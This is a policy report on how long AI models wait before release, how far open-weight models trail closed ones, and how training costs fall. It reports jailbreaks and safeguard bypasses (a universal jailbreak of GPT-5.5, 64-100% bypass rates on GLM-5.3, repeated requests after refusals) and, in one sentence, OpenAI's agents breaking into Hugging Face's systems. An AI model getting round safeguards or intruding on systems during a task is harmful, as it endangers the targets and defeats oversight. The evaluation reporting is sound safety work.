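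Evaluators may also test a different version from the one released. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way past them that works for many different requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. It says its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test that version, and that OpenAI was not obliged to wait until it could.

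Repairs come near the end of the wait because testers have to find a fault before engineers can fix it. An extra month of waiting helps little if the developer makes its last changes the day before release. A better measure of outside testing is the time between when evaluators receive the final model with its final safeguards and when the developer releases it. For GPT-5.5, that time may have been close to zero.

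### Mythos, Fable and the US government

Anthropic's Mythos models were delayed in several ways in 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when drafts of a blog post leaked.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of use. It had no plan to release the model to the public. On 2 June it extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries.

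A week later, on 9 June, the public got a model of the same class. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. When its filters flagged a request, a less capable Claude Opus model answered it. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was only for trusted partners.

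Mythos Preview never became generally available, so Fable 5 was not a late release of it. Counting from the first internal use of Mythos Preview, Glasswing members waited 42 days for a model of this class and the public waited 105 days. A single figure for the wait would therefore leave out one of these groups.

That same month, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for giving the US government early access to powerful new models. The government can test a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury are to develop classified benchmarks, focused on hacking, to decide which models qualify.

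The government gets at most 30 days before *limited* release, and may get much less. For a model like Mythos Preview, a full 30 days would have had to start by 8 March, which is within the 42 days that Anthropic waited anyway. The order lengthens the wait only if a developer starts the government's period late or the government finds something that needs fixing.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls now barred it from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, Lutnick acted after learning that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking capabilities. Officials also worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

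The Commerce Department restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the export controls four days later. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had also added a new classifier that blocks attempts to exploit software (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The public began to regain access on 1 July. By then, anyone who hadn't tried Fable 5 in its first three days had waited 127 days since Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

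OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Lawfare's title describes the government's measures as a de facto licensing system, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that has seen the government force a rival's model offline has a strong reason to treat a request as mandatory.

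Both June measures have a gap that the America First Policy Institute calls the undisclosed-models loophole. The order's testing system covers models that a developer plans to release. The order also mentions deciding whether models "under development" qualify, but it's unclear whether the government can test them at that stage. The export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently have used a stronger successor. The institute wants disclosure to start when a model matches or beats the company's best existing model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

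By the autumn Anthropic was releasing its restricted and public versions together. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns of risks in making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available. But the public no longer waits extra months for its version, which differs from the one for trusted partners in its safeguards.

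### Competition and hidden models

Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the wait. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no rival was close, and they doubt it could wait that long with a leading model now. They say companies tend to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos when they wrote, but they note that it had published evaluation results about a month after internal use began, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do.

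Delaney and Acharya expect the opposite, because as models get better at software engineering and research, a company gains more by keeping its best one for its own researchers. The gap between internal and public models could then widen, and some of the most important systems might never be released.

Buck and Anders also expect the wait to lengthen if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that the company pulls clearly ahead, because it would then feel less pressure to release. The two views differ mostly on whether, at a given time, a company has more to lose from a rival's product or more to gain from keeping its own model to itself. That depends on how close the rivals are and how much the models help with research.

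Events in 2026 partly support both views. Competition seemed to limit how long a company could hold back an ability. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer judged it similar to Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, if slightly worse. Anthropic released its own public version in June. But the public's long wait was deliberate, and limited releases make such waits easier to sustain, because a company can sell to selected partners and satisfy the government without giving everyone else the model.

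The America First Policy Institute says that in early 2026 undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It does not explain how it got this figure. Its only dated example of a delay is the four months for o3, and that example was over a year old.

It is at least plausible that companies' best internal models are two months ahead of public ones. If every model waits two months before release, the best model inside a company today is the one the public will get in two months. The known waits for Mythos-class models were 1.4 months for partners and 3.4 months for the public. The institute also mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If that was Mythos 5.1, it waited about two months, but this is a guess.

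Buck and Anders's median guess is that working inside a leading AI company is as informative as a crystal ball that shows the world 2.5 months ahead. Company staff they asked gave similar answers. They count everything useful for AI safety, including how companies train models to behave and how far they trust particular colleagues, and they think early knowledge of capabilities is a secondary part of it. Their number is similar to the institute's estimate of a lead in capability, but it can't confirm that estimate because it is an informed guess about the value of inside information.

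### The same wait at a faster pace

The same wait before release leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, as with the lag of open-weight models. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, providing new evidence on the speed of progress.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

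loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, against their release dates. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

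Suppose that a developer always keeps a new model for two months. At the old speed, the public's best model would be behind by

0.022 × 2/12 ≈ 0.004

At the new speed, it would be behind by

0.156 × 2/12 = 0.026

At the old speed, a gap that size would have required a 14-month wait. To keep the gap as small as it used to be, a developer would now have to cut the wait from two months to about nine days. No developer in the table of release delays came close to nine days, and some of the outside evaluations took nearly that long.

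The slope after February may not last, however. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have started from the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, loss is falling steeply because OpenAI is working through a backlog of research and computing power, and it should fall more slowly once the backlog is cleared.

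The data fit that story reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then dropped sharply by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model in the same record is further ahead still. However, OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and models divide text into tokens differently, which can shift the scores. METR also uses release dates, so a change in how long models wait before release would alter the slope even if research had continued at a steady pace.

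The reason for the fall matters less for anyone using a public model in 2026 than for predicting whether the same wait will leave as large a gap in 2027. If a backlog clears in six months, a model that waits two of those months still misses a third of the improvement.

Loss is also a poor guide to the capability gap between models, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers and actions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If one ingredient speeds up sevenfold, the gap between internal and public models does not necessarily grow sevenfold.

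Measures of capability show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. METR found a similar change for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. On either measure, the same wait before release would produce a capability gap nearly twice as large as before. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a two-month wait produces a gap of 2.3 points.

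Pachocki published the record to support a proposal under which developers would also wait before creating a stronger model. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and no developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the limits worked, staff would not have a stronger model to use privately while the public waited.

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of a limit on pretraining loss. One drawback is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't measure and which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the pause finding better ways to train. In either case, a company's internal models could keep improving while its pretraining loss stayed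 at the limit.

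## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

After a closed model is released, there is another delay before somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Estimates of this lag from 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months. They use different tests and rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. Its ECI estimate for early 2026 was four months, or 8 points (90% interval of 7 to 11). For the 2026 estimate, it took each day from 1 January to 28 May, looked up how long ago the closed frontier had been at about the level of that day's best open-weight model, and averaged the results.

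Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer on benchmarks with private questions, roughly 8 to 10 months in 2026, compared with 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions. These figures come from the LessWrong study that put DeepSeek's R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, which used 9 public benchmarks and 8 private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of target scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each target. They excluded cases where an important model was missing from the results, leaving about 110 measurements.

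CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. This is close to comparing open with closed, because most of the leading Chinese models have open weights. CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

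chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, at about the level of GPT-5, a model 8 months older. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

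Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability equal to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 6.1 months.

The shortest recent lag comes from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on the day a model's weights came out and compared the model only with closed models that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

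### Measurements of particular skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need deep expertise. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

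The upper figure comes from simulated company networks. In one of them, a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results are better for ranking models than for predicting what they could do to a real company.

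AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag had narrowed by the summer of 2026. It seems to have stayed about the same since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights came out. The lag is therefore 4.9 months, or longer if an earlier closed model could have done as well.

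Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high on it as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

The lag was about the same for a very different skill, working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning on 60 photos from three furniture builds. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The sample is small, but few developers are likely to have trained their models for this test.

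For long software tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. (Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI.) In Mozilla's fit, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so their lead is

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

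### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with the models. GLM-5.2 has had at least six measurements, and the longest lag is twice the shortest:

| Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
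| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Simulated company network, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |

Public test questions can leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Developers can also tune a model to do well on widely reported benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public ones.

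DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make the lag about two months. CAISI, which had committed to its own list of benchmarks in advance, got eight. The difference shows up when we compare V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
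|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 71% | 32% |

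Leaks and tuning can't explain the whole pattern, because the largest gap is on a public benchmark. DeepSeek hadn't reported a score on that benchmark, so it may have had less reason to tune for it. The mathematics and science tests also leave little room for a gap, because both models score above 90% on them.

Z.ai also rated its own model, GLM-5.2, more favorably than CAISI did. It placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

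Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in the LessWrong study, and this access may have helped closed models reach target scores sooner.

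The lag also depends on which closed models count. Raschka includes only models that the public could use, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level first available to the public with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had already reached that level when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, counting it would lengthen Ergo's lag from 175 days to 238. AISI, by contrast, compares open-weight models with Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for its capability tests, so it measured them at a strength that ordinary customers don't get.

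The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Raschka measures the lag on release day, when it is shortest, while Epoch AI's average includes the waits between releases. This difference may explain part of the disagreement about hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. On release day, the lag would have been about two months shorter, well within AISI's range.

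An overall score can also hide a weak spot. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index. But NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of success on any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is a side effect of distillation. A developer that trains on Claude's answers can't learn from the ones Anthropic's filters block.

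Some skills have no benchmark. The LessWrong researchers suspect that the lag is longer on real work than on any test, because the large closed developers have more business customers and learn from the problems those customers run into. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

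### Which figure to use

A company choosing an open-weight model for ordinary coding or writing can use the estimates from public benchmarks, since its tasks probably resemble the tests. Epoch AI's headline figure is four months, but its stricter figure of six months, based on when an open-weight model scores higher than the closed one, is safer. For unusual work, the estimate of 8 to 10 months from private benchmarks is a better guide.

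AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's of 6 to 7 are the right ones for planning defences against hacking. Defenders should plan around the short end, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Raschka's release-day figures are better for judging how quickly a single developer can catch up, which can take as little as 64 days.

None of these figures is a forecast of how far open-weight models will trail the current frontier. AISI made this point in July about the large jumps in hacking ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

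### The gap since 2023

Open-weight models started far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages scores on four benchmarks, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model, scored 75.7. By this measure, open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, and DeepSeek followed it with R1 in January 2025.

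The LessWrong study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Its public and private benchmarks show nearly the same curve, though they share no tests. A few odd benchmarks are therefore less likely to have produced the result, but both curves depend on the same few important releases.

In Raschka's figures, R1 had the longest lag of four open-weight models at release, at 130 days, compared with 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Llama's 71 days are counted from GPT-4o's release, so on this index Llama had caught up with a model that SemiAnalysis says open-weight developers were still trying to match until December. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table of ECI scores, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1 and the first version of GPT-4o scored 128.4, which counts as a match only if the rule allows for error.

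Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, three months and then four, are hard to compare. The first is an average over almost three years and the second over five months, so a short lag in 2024 could offset a long one in 2023 only in the first estimate. The scoring scale also changed. Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October table and 140.6 in the later one, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

By AISI's figures, the lag in hacking ability has shrunk from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin examined a popular chart that showed the lag shrinking, and found that the lag had stayed at just under five months across 18 benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind closed models.

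In Mozilla's fit to the METR data, open-weight models are also catching up, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, closed models' 1.74-fold lead would disappear in about 11 months. However, METR has tested few open-weight models, and a new closed model could easily change the result.

The evidence shows no clear trend in the lag since early 2025. The choice of test changes the estimated lag more than any reported trend does. Both open-weight and closed models have clearly become more capable. An open-weight model five months behind in late 2026 can do things that no model could do in 2025.

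The gap in points varies even more than the lag. Mozilla put it at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, well below Epoch AI's average of 8 for early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the same day, with an ECI score of 166, up from 162.5 for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November with a score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 8-point rise in ten weeks equals the average gap at the start of the year.

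### What publishing weights changes

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, the public gets the same ability, but the developer has less control over how people use it. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 on its own servers, filtered the requests, and could withdraw the model from everyone three days after release. Moonshot can filter requests to the copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it runs itself, and can withdraw that copy, but it can't do either with copies that others run.

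The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, close the account of a customer it catches planning a crime, and fix a flaw in its safeguards for everyone at once. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release a model's weights. People can then copy the model, pass it on and run it on private machines that nobody monitors, and the developer can't correct mistakes in those copies.

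Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Closed models are protected partly by filters that run on the developer's servers and check inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters. The rest of the protection comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo, often easily. CAISI found GLM-5.2's refusals moderately robust to cleverly worded prompts, but noted that people who host the model themselves can still get around them.

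Attackers may not need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, AISI simply repeated its requests.

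Deployed risk can jump on the day an open-weight model is released, even if a closed model reached the same score months earlier. If Claude's filters keep a criminal out, the open-weight model is that person's first access to that level of ability. This weakens the argument that a trailing model adds little marginal risk, which assumes that people who want to misuse a model already have a stronger one.

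Government checks may also miss that day. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risk but had not covered open ones as of August 2026.

Published weights can't be recalled, but this is a concern only when a model is capable enough to do a lot of harm. AISI's latest results suggest that open-weight models have reached the hacking ability that closed ones had in June 2026.

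### The case for open weights

Outside researchers need a model's weights to look at its internal activity, alter it and see what changes, which a closed developer's service doesn't allow. AISI uses open weights for part of its safety research. Open weights also stay the same, so another group can repeat an experiment a year later, when a closed developer may have changed or retired its model.

However, researchers can't check everything with the weights alone. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

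Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

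Both sides have a point, and whether a free model helps or hurts a defender probably depends on the defender. A technology company with its own security team can start using a new model within days. A hospital gains little from the model if nobody there has time to run it, but attackers can still use it against the hospital.

Open weights also put pressure on prices, because any company with enough hardware can offer the same model. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. Lambert expects open models to spread mainly in repetitive business tasks, which don't need the strongest model.

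Another benefit is independence. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a dispute with the US government, and its customers lost the model for almost three weeks. Users of GLM-5.2 don't face that risk, because Z.ai can't take back their copies. This makes open-weight models dependable, but it is also what worries AISI about them.

Open-weight models make their users only partly independent of the companies that develop them. Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American one, so a user who wants to stay near the frontier without depending on an American company has to rely on a few Chinese companies to keep releasing open weights. Those companies could stop at any time, though the models already released would keep working.

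Many of the benefits of open weights don't require models near the frontier. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants offline on a farmer's phone. Someone could support these uses and still want developers to hold back the weights of the strongest hacking models. The harder cases are safety research on the newest models and defence against attackers who use them, because delaying the release of weights also hinders this work.

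## Why reproducing a frontier result becomes cheap

Many open-weight developers stay within months of the best closed models on far smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Followers can keep up partly because a result gets cheaper to reproduce every year after someone first achieves it.

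### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the path from money to ability in two steps. Hardware price-performance, f_h, gives the number of arithmetic operations that a developer can buy with i dollars. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, gives the performance that a model reaches after that many operations of training. Performance p therefore depends on the investment through both functions:

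p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same investment i buys higher performance p. The model assumes that developers have enough training data. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. This measure tends to rise smoothly, while the abilities people care about, such as writing working code, can appear abruptly.

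Rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). It also lets developers who could already afford that level achieve higher performance on the same budget (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a big AI company, a business with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the big company can afford to do it first, then the business, and eventually the individual. But the same improvements also let the big company do more with its larger budget, so by then its best model is far ahead. A result can therefore become very cheap to reproduce without the leaders losing their lead.

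Leaders have also raised their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders now publish less, too. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4, so outsiders no longer get all of the leaders' efficiency gains.

SemiAnalysis sees the lead as a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of method, such as reasoning, and others work out what it did and close the gap until the next jump. Interconnects calls open models' position "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

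The lead does fade on tasks with a maximum possible score. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves it.

For the risk of deployed systems, the access effect matters more than the lead. The number of people who can build a model capable enough to help someone carry out a cyberattack keeps growing, however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues hope the leaders' stronger models can help defend against these weaker ones. They doubt this works in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed.

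### What a $100 million result costs later

Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on computing to train a model, and that the number of operations needed for the same performance then falls threefold a year. Each operation also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, which is a factor of √2, or 1.41, a year. The two factors multiply, so after t years

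cost = $100 million / (3 × 1.41)^t

| Years later | Better methods only | Better methods and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33.3 million | $23.6 million |
| 2 | $11.1 million | $5.6 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1.3 million |

The performance effect is just as large as this access effect. A leader that still spends $100 million in the third year gets a model that would have cost $7.6 billion at the start.

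By the same numbers, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait 19 months before it can afford to reproduce the leader's result, and one with a hundredth has to wait 38 months.

Three real cases have been somewhat slower than this example:

| Result | First cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold |
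| GPT-3's performance | At least $4.6 million in 2020 | About a tenth of that in 2022 | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2's performance | About $43,000 in 2019 | $73 in 2026 | 2.5-fold |

The first two come from Pilz and colleagues, and the GPT-3 figure rests on a claim by Mosaic, a company that sold model training. The third comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, and concerns nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100 chips. The post's rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips, and 8-fold from better training data.

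All these figures are for one successful training run. A developer that doesn't yet know what works also has to pay for the runs that fail.

### How fast the cost falls

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a formula to test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its date, which stands in for better methods. The paper's best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

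Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind this gain, which totals 22,000-fold over the whole period. They trained small models with and without the best-known inventions. At that scale, everything they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold.

The rest of the gain appeared only as models grew. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.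 The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

This makes the historical rate a poor guide to the access effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, without improving the design. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs would still have grown every year, and this would have counted as progress under the formula. But a transformer of a given ability would have needed as many operations in 2025 as in 2018, so nobody with a smaller budget would have gained anything from better methods.

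Small developers therefore gain less than the headline rate suggests. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only about 20-fold over the whole period. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gives a 32-fold gain in ten years. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly found that three improvements that work at any size cut compute 3.5-fold on a small model, while those that need scale can cut it 10- to 50-fold or more.

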